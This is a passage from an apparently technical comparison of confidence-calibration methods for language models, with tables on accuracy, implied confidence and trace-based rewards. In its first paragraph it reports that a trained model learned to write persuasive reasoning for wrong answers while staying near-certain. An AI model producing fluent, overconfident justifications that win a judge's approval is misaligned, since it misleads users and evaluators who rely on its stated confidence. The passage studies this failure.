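| Training | Accuracy | Implied mean confidence | Support score | Average gap |
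|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Correctness reward | 54.6% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CoRA | 55.6% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Confidence stayed at 0.98 while the model got almost half the questions wrong. The reasoning behind the wrong answers must have had an average support score of at least 0.87, even if the reasoning behind every correct answer scored perfectly. The model had learned to write more persuasive reasoning for wrong answers as well as right ones. It hadn't merely learned one judge's preferences, because the evaluation used a different judge from training.

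The results are better on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, where a judge can check the arithmetic more easily than it can check a diagnosis. Gemma's implied confidence fell from 0.92 with the correctness reward to 0.89 with CoRA, and its accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.4%.

### Can a response satisfy both parts and still be wrong?

The seven methods differ in what they need and in how well their tests isolate the effect of selection:

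| Method | Needs reference answers | Compared with answer confidence | Compared with trace confidence | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention chain | No | Yes | Yes | None, but at most ten tokens |
| CoT-UQ | No | Yes | No | None |
| Guided by Gut | Yes | No | No | None |
| SIF | No | No | Yes | Separate test of the minimum length |
| ERR+ | Yes | No | Yes, through PEAR | Three ways of dividing by length |
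| COMPASS | No | No | No | None |
| CoRA | Yes | No | No | None |

Combining answer and trace confidence can catch some bad responses that answer confidence misses. Two COMPASS responses reach the same correct answer, but one has a trace reward of 0.849 and the other, which drifts into gibberish, has 0.093. The model would probably also assign a low probability to a trace borrowed from another question, like those in the Amazon study, even though it copies the trace's conclusion with near certainty.

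Combining the two scores doesn't help with fluent mistakes like the one in the shirt example, where both responses have the same answer confidence and the wrong one has the higher trace confidence. Adding the scores, multiplying them or taking the lower one all rank the wrong response first. No formula in which more confidence always helps can put the corrected response ahead. Penalizing the difference between the two scores also fails, because the difference is larger for the corrected response.

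Neither score contains the information needed to rank the right response first. A reference answer provides it directly, as in Guided by Gut and ERR+. Agreement among the model's answers provides it only when the most common answer is right, and a judge does so only if it can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.
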